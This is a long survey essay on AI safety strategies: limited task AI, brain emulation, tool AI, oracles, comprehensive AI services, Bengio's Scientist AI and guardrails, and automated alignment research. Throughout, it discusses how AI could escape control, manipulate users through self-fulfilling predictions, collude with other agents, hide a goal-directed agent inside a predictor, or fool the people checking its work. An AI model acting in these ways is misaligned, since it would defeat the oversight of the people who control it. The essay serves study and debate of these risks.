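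Hubinger does not think the subject matter alone would make the system safe. He expects the best possible STEM AI would have the usual instrumental reasons to come into conflict with humans, and hopes the training and the tools would keep it from reaching that point. A model that reasons only about permitted subjects might still create another model that reasons about forbidden ones. Developers could try to prevent the system from running any internal search for ways to achieve goals, or to make sure that every such search aims only at its immediate result. He is unsure which would be right, but he thinks both would be easier in a system that does not model people.

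How much developers give up by limiting an AI to STEM depends on what they want it for. If they want cures for major illnesses or the profits from nanotechnology, STEM AI might serve them as well as any other advanced AI. But it was the only one of Hubinger's eleven proposals that could not do alignment work at all. It might even make things worse, because the new technology could help people build powerful AI sooner without helping them align it. Hubinger suggests concentrating on applications that could help with alignment, such as brain emulation, though he says it is quite unclear whether that would work.

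### Limits on effort, side effects and self-modification

Bounded effort, which Arbital calls "mild optimization", is a limit on how hard the AI tries. If its users ask for one pink car, it paints one car pink and stops. Without this limit, even an AI with a bounded task could keep gathering resources to make sure the car stayed pink, as the button-pressing machine would to protect its button.

The obvious method, having the AI accept any plan that is good enough, does not rule out excessive plans. An AI might accept every plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. Building a second AI that tries as hard as possible might have a 99 per cent chance, so the first AI could choose that plan. The AI would have to limit its effort in every part of its thinking, including when it modifies itself or builds other machines, and nobody has a design that reliably does this. *An artificially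 structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also describes removing these pressures from an AI capable of a pivotal act as very difficult. Even if the method worked, the AI would sometimes stop at a mediocre result that a little more effort would have improved.

Low impact means limiting what the AI changes beyond its task. An AI asked to fill a cauldron with water might build a self-replicating robot that fills the cauldron and then floods the surrounding towns. If its developers tried to prevent this by teaching it that floods are bad, they would also have to think of every other disaster. They might instead have it avoid all large effects that the task does not require, in the hope that "large" is easier to define than "bad".

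A simple definition of low impact can still go wrong. The AI might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes, or, if its task were to paint cars, alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour. It might also cancel out the good consequences of its task, since they count as effects too. These failures come from trying very hard to minimise impact, so a low-impact AI probably also needs limits on its effort. The AI would also waste time avoiding harmless effects and asking about others. A pivotal act changes the world a great deal by definition, so the users would have to allow that one enormous effect without allowing others.

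A ban on self-modification would keep the AI running on algorithms that people wrote and understand. Its developers could keep monitoring the same processes, and the safety measures they had tested would apply to the system that did the work. They would give up any ability the AI could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how large that gain is or when it begins, so a group that accepted the ban might lose to one that didn't. *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that developers can add new capabilities without having a system modify itself, which is a reason to expect a smaller loss.

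The ban is also difficult to enforce. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently. An AI that wanted to think differently could likewise build a separate machine to do it. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI might have its own reason not to create a more capable successor, which could be as dangerous to it as a more capable AI is to people. This might make developers' work easier, but a tool like a calculator is not a rival, so an AI that feared a successor could still build tools that let it think in ways its developers could not follow.

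### Fifty researchers for ten thousand years

Brain emulation is the standard example of a task for an AI with these limits, though nobody can yet emulate a human brain. In the example, the AI can build molecular machinery but is not allowed to model minds in detail. Its users ask it to build a device that scans human brains and emulates them at high speed with as little error as possible. It must do this without running whole brains as tests. The users then scan fifty researchers and run the emulations at 10,000 times normal speed.

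In one calendar year, the emulated researchers would do 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work. Half a million ordinary researchers could do as much in that year, but each would have only one year to build on earlier results, while each emulated researcher would have 10,000. The emulated researchers could finish a century of work in less than four days, so they might not need the whole year. According to Arbital, decades or centuries of unhurried research could plausibly be enough by itself to determine whether the future is very good or nearly worthless.

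The speed helps less with anything that happens outside the simulation. The researchers would wait 27 of their years for a laboratory experiment that takes one day. They would gain most in mathematics and theory, and in any computing that they could speed up as much as themselves. If alignment turned out to depend on training large models and observing them, the speed of work outside the simulation would still limit much of their progress.

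Most of the danger comes before the researchers start work, when the AI designs and builds the equipment. It must already be extremely good at engineering to do this, so a mistake about its goal could be fatal before anybody is scanned. The scans are also risky. Arbital's list of possible existential catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the brain's basic algorithms and quickly leads to an unaligned AI based on them.

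The AI also needs a criterion for what counts as an accurate emulation. Arbital's *Faithful simulation* explains why "as little error as possible" is not a sufficient instruction. Brains are almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow and no emulation will behave exactly like the original. Somebody has to decide which differences matter. A small but consistent error in how the AI models serotonin, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, could turn an emulated researcher into a psychopath, who might then spend centuries designing the AI that everyone else was going to rely on.

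The simplest check would be to run many emulated brains and compare them with real ones, but this would require the detailed models of people that the limit forbids, and might amount to mind crime. Arbital's proposal is for the AI to check smaller pieces instead, up to perhaps two neighbouring columns of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), in the hope that faithful pieces would make a faithful brain. Errors too small to notice in one cell might still add up if they all went in the same direction. A commenter proposed training a second system, as capable as the first, to tell the emulation from the original. According to the reply, this might fail because the AI might in effect avoid knowing about inconvenient differences, or because an equally capable judge might always find some difference, even in a perfectly good emulation. It might also fail because tests on single columns could miss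 errors that together gave the person an 80 per cent chance of schizophrenia.

Operators could catch some errors by running the first volunteer at normal speed and having people who knew him talk to him. That would not reveal a fault that took two hundred years to appear. Operators could also compare several researchers' work, but if the same error affected all the researchers, they might agree and still be wrong.

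### Abilities do not come in separate modules

This view assumes that developers can give an AI one ability and withhold another. Arbital points out that a general AI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so developers can't simply set the two at different levels. An AI that chooses actions by their expected results may also have no "drive" or "emotion" to remove, which some people have proposed as a way to make an AI less ambitious. More ability is also useful for almost any goal, so developers would have to stop the AI from acquiring it in many different places.

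This is a particular problem for Yudkowsky, since he expects a system that learns to drive red cars to learn to drive blue ones. But his argument was about what ordinary training produces. A limited AI would need a different kind of training, or a design that people understood well enough to find the real divisions between its abilities. Matter and minds may be easier to separate than cars and planes, because the laws of physics don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

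Developers could enforce the separation by requiring human approval for every new subject that the AI models. This could work if new subjects were rare. If the AI tried to start a new line of thought about people once a second, its operators would have to reject each attempt, and they might eventually miss one. Developers could also control what the AI learns from. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a computer-generated world to learn much less about people than one trained on human writing and video. Today's leading general models are trained largely on human writing, so a group that avoided it would give up much of the data that made those models capable. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training, which would require a smaller sacrifice if it worked reliably.

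### Whether a task is easier to describe than a person's wishes

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's plans, one alignment researcher questioned whether vague human values are harder to specify than a physical job, as they seem to be. Suppose the job is to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. Placing the strawberry is simple enough to specify, but which side effects are "undesirable" depends on nearly everything people care about. By contrast, what an agent wants might have a fairly short mathematical definition that applies to any agent. The AI could then find the agent it is supposed to serve and work out that agent's goals.

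Yudkowsky replied that people do not come with a readable list of goals. Developers would have to train the AI on human judgements about ordinary situations while it was still weak enough to be safe, then trust it to extend those judgements to very strange situations once it was powerful. The people who judge its answers can also be fooled. He thought this approach would be much harder than training an AI to accept correction. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that the limited task might be harder than building a sovereign, but he did not think anybody could build a working sovereign within the year or two developers might have. He also thought an AI with a nearly correct understanding of human values could do much worse things than a limited one with a nearly correct task.

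Another participant doubted that anyone could define side effects without much information about human values. One answer is to restrict what the AI pays attention to. Its developers might have it think only about building a machine inside a particular box. The critic objected that the AI could destroy everything outside the box even while ignoring it, for example by releasing as much heat as a nuclear bomb. The idea's defender agreed that this would be frightening in an extremely intelligent system. He had in mind one only slightly better than the best humans, in a remote place such as Antarctica, with people watching for heat and poisonous waste. The waste would at least not be deliberately hidden from them. But he knew of no research that would let developers control an AI's attention in this way.

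In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano defended an AI that predicts what its users would ask for instead of waiting for instructions. He thought a task-directed AI would be at a severe disadvantage because people would have to take part in every longer-term decision, often with help from other AIs that also needed human decisions. He also expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since an AI does not need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user would not ask to be killed.

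Christiano imagined taking a safe task-directed AI and replacing most of its questions to the user with predictions of the user's answers. The new system could fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or if the original would have failed too. This seems right, but it assumes that somebody has already built the safe original. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful search for plans might find one that would kill the user but that the user would approve by mistake. Correctly predicting the user's answer would not prevent this.

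Christiano and Yudkowsky were partly comparing different limits on an AI. Christiano's AI has to model its users in order to predict them, so it can't be ignorant of people. Yudkowsky's AI can be ignorant of people, but only if its developers can define a large side effect without asking what people would mind. Christiano doubted that they could.

### The pivotal tool and its users

In 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, collected what he called "success stories", the ways researchers hoped their work might lead to a good future. In one, the "pivotal tool", people use a task-directed AI or an oracle to perform one limited but pivotal act, after which the AI stops and waits for instructions.

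The other four differ mainly in how much the AI does by itself and what the rest of the world has to do. A "sovereign singleton" takes over the world and improves it according to human values. A "corrigible contender" acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AIs that may be less safe. An "interim quality-of-life improver" cures diseases and solves technical problems while governments hold back more dangerous systems. A "research assistant" helps a leading project extend its lead. Dai rated them as follows:

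| Success story | Difficulty of the safety problem | Reliance on human safety | Lead over competitors | Global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Very high | Low | High | Not assumed |
| Pivotal tool | Medium | High | High | Not assumed |
| Corrigible contender | High | High | None | Not assumed |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Low | Medium | None | Assumed |
| Research assistant | Low | Medium | Low | Not assumed |

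A pivotal tool poses an easier technical problem than a sovereign but relies more on people. Dai uses "human safety" to mean whether people keep good judgement when AI gives them new powers and choices. They might gain power faster than their morals could adjust, or be persuaded by a mistaken philosophical argument. An AI that knew nothing about minds would be poor at producing such arguments, but it could still give its users far too much power.

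The tool's users might also misuse it deliberately, which Arbital calls the obvious disadvantage of a task-directed AI. They are tempted again each time they choose its next task, whereas the builders of a sovereign are tempted mainly during development, before they have any special power over other people. Limits on the AI's thinking offer little protection, because an AI that can build brain scanners without understanding people can probably build weapons the same way.

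One commenter replied that he was imagining highly competent and careful users, whose first act would prevent most of these problems. They might ask for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption as possible. Dai answered that careful users would make a disaster less likely, but the plan would still depend on their care. He also asked what they would do next, since they would have an extremely powerful AI that obeyed orders, many governments would want it, and their unilateral act would have badly destabilised international relations.

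Using the AI to emulate researchers might let its users avoid ruling anybody, but they would have to choose which fifty people to emulate and decide who could switch the emulations off. While people outside deliberated for a week, the emulated researchers would experience almost two centuries.

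## The view that tools and predictors without goals are enough

A task-directed AI still acts on the world, even if it knows nothing about people. Other researchers would restrict an AI's actions but not its knowledge. Their AI might understand people, molecules and computer security better than any expert, but it would only report its conclusions, and it would have no goal that depended on how anyone used them.

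### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool.

His example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program depends on whether the user takes the route, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose.

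Karnofsky describes each kind of system as a pair of instructions. An agent calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given its data, and then takes that action. A tool makes the same calculation but then shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can make a system show the action instead of taking it, without making the system less intelligent. Karnofsky thought this was possible with practically all existing software. For example, IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its best guesses with a score for each.

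Karnofsky wanted a tool because he had little faith in building a superintelligent agent directly. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the agent's goals were friendly, he would put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. With a tool, people could examine and experiment with proposed goals before building any agent.

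He also answered two technical worries. Collecting data is a kind of action, but a tool that needed more data could tell its users what to collect and why. It could also help improve itself, in a process that stopped after a fixed number of rounds and produced another tool.

Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "show people plans instead of acting" is easy to say in English but very hard to turn into a safe program. Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicted the outcome of every possible action and reported which action was best. No real program could do this for a hard problem, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by working out the structure of the puzzle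 and writing a new kind of program. A tool that answered questions like this better than people would have to be able to do original research and write its own code.

Explaining the answer is also difficult. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool says that a certain protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold into the right shape. The builders might therefore require plans that users can understand, but then the tool has to choose what to tell them, and its choice affects what they do. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that he will certainly die of it soon. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

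That failure can happen only if the AI chooses its report by predicting the reader's reaction, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. But someone would have to write or train the part of the tool that produces explanations. Developers now commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, which at least indirectly rewards a system for its effect on the reader.

Language models have since partly supported both men's views. A model trained only to continue human text has a great deal of knowledge and no goal of its own, so Karnofsky was right that the two can be separated. However, a developer can turn the same model into an agent by giving it a goal in words, asking what somebody with that goal would do next, and carrying out the answer.

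### Oracles

An oracle can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this could be dangerous even if the oracle's only goal were accuracy. An oracle that tried to be as accurate as possible over many years would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

Some predictions also cause the outcome they predict. Suppose an oracle has to predict whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 95 per cent chance, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it announces a 2 per cent chance, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so the oracle could choose between them based on a hidden preference without seeming less accurate.

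One remedy, which Bengio and colleagues take from earlier work on oracles, is to ask the oracle what would happen if somebody deleted its answer before anyone read it. In that case the forecast can't influence the bank, so the oracle no longer has a choice between two accurate answers. But the users then learn what would happen without a forecast, which is less helpful if they want to know what will happen once they have one.

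The imaginary world must also be consistent with the oracle's knowledge. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that X is true. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and every answer fits equally well. Because the oracle could again give any of them, Bengio and colleagues want it to reject such questions.

Drexler's remedy for manipulation is different. He suggests that an AI adviser rank options by how well things would go if the client took each one, without considering how to get the client to take it. When ranking treatments for the patient above, such an AI would gain nothing by frightening him. Drexler acknowledges that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

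### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler's main proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* is that people can have general AI without building a general agent, because a large collection of separate systems could do the many jobs they need done. He calls this comprehensive AI services. A service can be limited to one task without being limited in what it knows. For example, a translation service might be better than any human translator and know a great deal about the world, because that knowledge helps it translate, but its only job would still be translation.

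Larger jobs can be divided among several services. To design a bridge, one service might turn the client's wishes into requirements, others might propose designs and simulate the loads on them, and another might estimate the cost of each design. People would compare the results and decide what to build. The process involves a lot of planning, but no single system has the goal of getting the bridge built.

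A collection like this, however large, cannot do a job that nobody has made a service for. A general agent would learn the new job, while in Drexler's model people would use a service that develops new services. He regards this ability to develop whatever skill is needed as equivalent to general intelligence.

AI research can be divided in the same way, into tasks such as proposing a network design, preparing data, training the network and testing it. Each task can have its own specialised tools, and better tools make it faster to develop the next ones. AI technology as a whole could therefore improve itself at a growing rate without any program that rewrites its own code. People could guide and monitor the research without having to approve every step. Drexler expects that by the time anyone could easily build a powerful self-modifying agent, AI services would already provide nearly everything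 they might want it for.

The difficult part is coordinating the services. If people decide which service to use next, they limit the speed of the whole system. If they leave that decision to another service and give it a large goal and plenty of time, the services together may start to behave like an agent, even though none of them is one. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding this need further study. He also accepts that the services could help bad actors and make it easier to build a dangerous general agent.

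The most capable AI systems have also turned out to be generalists. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the benefits of learning about many subjects at once, which lets a system reason by analogy between them. This makes a world of thousands of separate specialist systems seem less likely, but it doesn't contradict Drexler's view that a system with broad knowledge can have a bounded task.

### How Scientist AI would work

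Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals, in the sense that it prefers some outcomes to others. Removing any one of these should be enough to prevent escape. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and affect the world only through the probabilities it reports. They restrict both its goals and its ways to affect the world because agency comes in degrees and one restriction might fail.

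The design begins with a world model, which generates explanations for the data people have given it. The explanations are statements about causes and effects, and each gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is. Each extra bit of length halves an explanation's starting weight, so one that is ten bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. The world model keeps many explanations at once rather than only the best one.

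Much of the data is human writing, which contains lies and mistakes. The system therefore tries to explain why somebody wrote that a drug works. The drug may work, or the writer may be mistaken or want to sell it. A model that merely imitates text does not distinguish between what somebody wrote and what is true, and may learn to imitate the motives behind a claim as well as the claim itself.

The inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is true, averaged over all the explanations according to their weights. Calculating this exactly would take far too long, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly from imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page, although playing it well takes a large network. With more computing power, the network should get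 closer to the single correct probability, so they expect the system to become safer as it grows.

Finally, a guardrail uses these probabilities to check what another AI wants to do. Suppose that an agent runs a town's waterworks and proposes to switch off the main purification system for an hour to update its software. All the numbers here are invented. The world model has three explanations of some odd readings from the backup system:

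| Explanation of the readings | Weight | Chance that people fall ill if it is true | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is faulty and the backup works | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| The backup works but starts slowly | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| The backup is broken | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |

The total chance of harm is 1.32 per cent. If the operators set the threshold at 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the update. A system that used only the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent and allow the update.

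The guardrail also has to deal with unclear instructions. Suppose the threshold is 2 per cent and the operators have told the guardrail to prevent "harm to residents". If this means only illness, the update is acceptable. If it could also mean leaving homes without water, and there is a 3 per cent chance of that, the guardrail should block the update. Bengio and colleagues want it to reject an action that is too risky on even one plausible reading of the rule.

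The threshold is harder to set than the example suggests. If an agent took a hundred independent actions, each with a 1 per cent chance of harm, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. An agent that acts millions of times needs a far lower threshold, and the guardrail's estimates must be accurate at that level. Bengio and colleagues point out that aviation keeps the rate of catastrophic failure below one per billion flight hours, and that nobody can yet measure AI's risks nearly as precisely.

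Besides checking other systems, a Scientist AI could help with research by estimating how much each possible experiment would narrow down the competing explanations. People would then choose an experiment and carry it out. But a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and following the advice. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system check questions and answers for this kind of risk. They add that preventing misuse will also take laws and treaties.

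### Proofs in place of probabilities

ARIA, a British government research agency, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop a stricter kind of check. People would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise description of what counts as safe. A powerful AI would then have to show that its solution stayed within those limits, using a proof or another guarantee that a simpler program could check. As with the provability oracle, nobody would have to trust the AI that produced the proof, but here the proof would be about something useful in itself, such as a controller for a power grid.

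A controller with such a proof might keep every voltage within the stated range and still cause a blackout through an effect missing from the model. Bengio and colleagues regard imperfect descriptions of safety as a problem for every method based on formal certification, which is one reason they prefer a guardrail that considers several readings of a rule. But the two methods could work together. For instance, a simpler AI with guaranteed limits might take over when the guardrail rejects an action.

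This approach seems best suited to engineering problems where people can say exactly what they want. It would be much harder to state a theorem whose proof would show that an AI's political advice is safe.

### Narrow agents and collusion

Bengio and colleagues accept some agents, such as a self-driving car, which chooses its own actions but is unlikely to know enough about the rest of the world to escape human control. They suggest that developers could use a general Scientist AI to generate examples from one carefully chosen field, then train a narrow system on those examples. This system would be superhuman in that field but have no expertise in persuasion or hacking. They argue that it could not escape by itself, although it might find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

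Several narrow agents might be more dangerous together than separately. If one is good at hacking and another at persuasion, and both would achieve their goals better by cooperating at people's expense, they have a reason to do so even if nobody programmed them to. Cooperation might be especially easy for copies of the same system, because they would share the same goals. Bengio and colleagues therefore regard a system with no agency as the safest kind.

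Drexler is more optimistic. He argues that collusion among superintelligent oracles is fragile, and that people can disrupt it by controlling the conditions it depends on. For example, they could compare answers from systems that have different designs and training and have never communicated. This is easier with oracles that answer one question and then stop than with agents that work alongside each other for months.

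### What LawZero has built

In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its first product is supposed to be a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero hopes to work with firms such as the Canadian developer Cohere, and perhaps later to build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

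Their most detailed argument so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which Bengio's team released in July. It depends on a property called consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Suppose a company published an AI's election forecasts and then trained it on whether they came true. The AI could do better by influencing voters, so training might gradually teach it to do so. A predictor that learns only by explaining a fixed set of old records gets no benefit from influencing people.

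*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, reports that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers and nothing in the training encourages that. If the complete system needs to search the web or use a tool, separate code that people can inspect does this, with a guardrail around it. LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

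A mathematical argument of this kind holds only if its conditions are met, and nobody has shown that a predictor as capable as today's best models would meet them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the inference methods their approach needs had been tried only on fairly small problems in particular fields. LawZero (2026) announced later in July that it would use computing resources donated by the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the system at a larger scale. On its research page, LawZero lists theoretical papers and experiments on existing language models, and writes that it expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for AI agents.

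### Whether anybody would settle for a tool

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky also questioned whether software naturally develops into tools. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. Trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. Engineers leave people out wherever consulting them is more trouble than it is worth, and users rarely notice this software because it never requires their input.

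The writer Gwern Branwen turned this into a general argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Somebody has to read a tool's advice before acting on it, so a competitor who lets the AI act will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also thinks that agency makes a system more intelligent, because an AI that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources. If so, a tool would also give worse advice than an agent.

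The first part has described well what companies want to build. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported in January that Bengio himself acknowledges that most leading laboratories favour agents because they want quick profits and lower costs.

Karnofsky had expected the objection and argued that a programmer who releases an untested agent to win a race is already ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to slow down to use a theory of friendly goals. He concluded that people would need security measures to stop such programmers. This is a fair answer to MIRI, but it implies that tools would not be enough by themselves.

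Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI. This is plausible when a decision takes weeks and good judgement matters more than speed, but less so in trading or cyber defence, where a person who stops to think may lose. Bengio answers that people don't need agents to get most of the benefits of AI. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he calls the choice between agents and no benefits a false one. A Scientist AI that ranks experiments by how much they would reveal gets some of the advantage that Branwen attributes to agents, but people still have to approve and run each experiment, so the difference in speed remains.

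### Whether hard questions need a goal

Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example raises a more basic concern, that an AI may already be an agent in the respects that matter if it can answer hard questions only by setting itself smaller goals, choosing what to investigate and writing programs to help.

Bengio and colleagues agree that planning and reasoning are both searches for a good solution among many possibilities, but they stress a difference in where the results take effect. A system trained by reward learns to change the world to get more reward. During its training, a Scientist AI changes only its own internal numbers to explain a fixed set of data. A search for the shortest solution to a Rubik's Cube could be extremely powerful and still involve no preference about anything outside the puzzle.

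This works less well if the question is about what to do. Bengio and colleagues accept that if users ask for plans, some of the dangers of agents could return. The plans most likely to succeed might be the ones a ruthless agent would choose, and they might follow the wording of a safety rule while defeating its purpose. A guardrail would then have to catch them. Users who wanted to change the course of AI development would probably ask for such plans.

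A hidden agent might also develop inside the system. Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely because an explanation that contained an agent's secret instructions would be longer, and would therefore start with much less weight. It would probably also predict the data less well, because the network would use some of its limited computation for the agent's plotting.

Bengio and colleagues' argument seems strong against goals that do nothing to improve predictions, but it is weaker if some kind of goal-directed thinking makes predictions better. An explanation that is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. It makes up that disadvantage if it gives each of about 700 observations a probability 1 per cent higher, and an advanced AI would learn from vastly more observations. The argument then depends on whether the most accurate way of thinking about hard questions involves goals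 that extend beyond the question. Nobody has settled this, and Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

### Other people's agents

A safe predictor, like Yudkowsky's sponge, would not stop a less careful company from building a dangerous agent. Bengio's main answer is the guardrail, which other developers could add to their agents. This asks less of them than switching to tools. TRT World reports that he wants to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for a version as large as the leading models. One of LawZero's leaders told The Logic that they would celebrate even if nobody bought their product, as long as the reason was that everyone else's models had become nearly as safe.

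A guardrail could be expensive. Bengio thinks it has to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, because a more intelligent agent could find actions whose harm the guardrail would not predict. Each improvement in agents would therefore require an equally capable predictor. A developer could save money by using an older guardrail or setting a high threshold, and the product would look much the same to customers.

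A guardrail also does nothing about an agent whose owner refuses to install one. Bengio and colleagues themselves write that a single such agent could secretly prepare and release a contagious virus, and that people might then need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine, even with help from superintelligent AI.

Bengio and colleagues hope that safe predictors would also make international agreement easier. Governments might be more willing to restrict dangerous agents if they could get new medicines and scientific discoveries without them, but they would still have to enforce the restrictions. Bengio and colleagues accept that regulations and treaties cannot remove the danger entirely, and that defending humanity against a rogue system might eventually take a superintelligent agent that people could trust. One question they would like a Scientist AI to help answer is whether anyone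 can build such an agent.

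## The view that the decisive task is alignment research

Bengio's team sees alignment research as one possible use for a safe predictor, but other researchers would make it the main use of the first AI systems that are roughly as capable as human scientists. These systems would still be too weak to take over the world, but developers could run many fast copies of them to do the research that would make later, stronger systems safe.

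In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that a possible pivotal act was for AI to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". He thought alignment research depends mostly on understanding the world, which he expected AI to master well before it mastered seeking power.

The idea of using AI to help align AI predates this debate. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person works with several copies of an AI on questions that neither could answer alone. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the team and repeat the process with that AI, so that each generation helps people supervise the next. In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research. A year later, he and Ilya Sutskever set up a team at OpenAI whose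 first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after both men left. Leike moved to Anthropic, which now runs experiments of this kind.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the plan in two essays in 2025. In the first, he argued that people should use AI labour to improve their ability to handle the alignment problem, an approach he called "AI for AI safety". The second, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, covers the part of that approach he considers especially important, automating alignment research. In a talk at Anthropic, posted as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he called this basically the key question for solving alignment.

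Carlsmith compares two ways of reaching a safe superintelligence. People could design it by themselves, or they could first build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that the second way can't be harder, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be a safe alignment researcher. It might be only slightly easier, though, if aligning the researcher involves most of the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts that it does but admits that this is open to dispute.

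The plan also works only if people can check the research more easily than they could do it themselves. AI must be able to do the research before becoming too dangerous to use. It must also speed up safety research at least as much as it speeds up capability research, the work of making AI more powerful.

### Telling good research from bad

People who can't tell good alignment research from bad can neither train an AI to do it well nor know when to rely on the results. Carlsmith points out that people usually judge a piece of work partly by where it came from. Someone checking a string theory textbook for accuracy can follow the arguments, but can also find out who wrote and reviewed it. A detective may believe a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one that good, but the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. People know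 less about an AI's motives than about a colleague's, so they may have to examine its work more strictly.

How well people can judge alignment research depends on the kind of research. Some of it produces results that can be scored, such as how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. Some of it resembles ordinary science. For example, researchers who trained language models to write insecure code found that the models became misaligned more generally, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about both kinds, because people have a good record of judging similar work in physics and biology.

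Carlsmith is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include defining agency and deciding whether a safety plan has missed an important danger. People also have to rely on argument in philosophy and politics, and they often keep disagreeing. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research, though building the automated researcher may not.

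Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would try to reproduce those results with the AI's help, perhaps by listening to two copies of it argue opposite sides. Success would be some evidence that the method lets people judge research they don't fully understand. He acknowledges that such a test is harder to run in philosophy, where people often don't know the right answer.

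Yudkowsky doubts that people can check the part of alignment research that matters. He says checking an answer is easier than inventing one in most fields because people can test it or already know what makes an answer good. But nobody can safely test a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also points out that people have argued for ten years about whether he or Christiano is right, even though he says both men are honest, and an AI might not be. If people reward whichever plans convince them, the AI may learn what convinces people instead of what works. Yudkowsky thinks asking for a mathematical proof doesn't help much either, because anyone who could state the right theorem would already have done 99.99 per cent of the work.

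He offers his own research as an example of what a checker could miss. He invented a theory of decision-making in which agents can cooperate without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do. He says that before he published it, someone who knew the theory could have proposed a reasonable-sounding design for a superintelligence that would kill everyone else and reward the designer, and nobody else would have known what to look for.

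Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, because people can see whether the results are good. He and Carlsmith therefore agree that people can check some alignment research, but they disagree about how much of the rest people could ever check.

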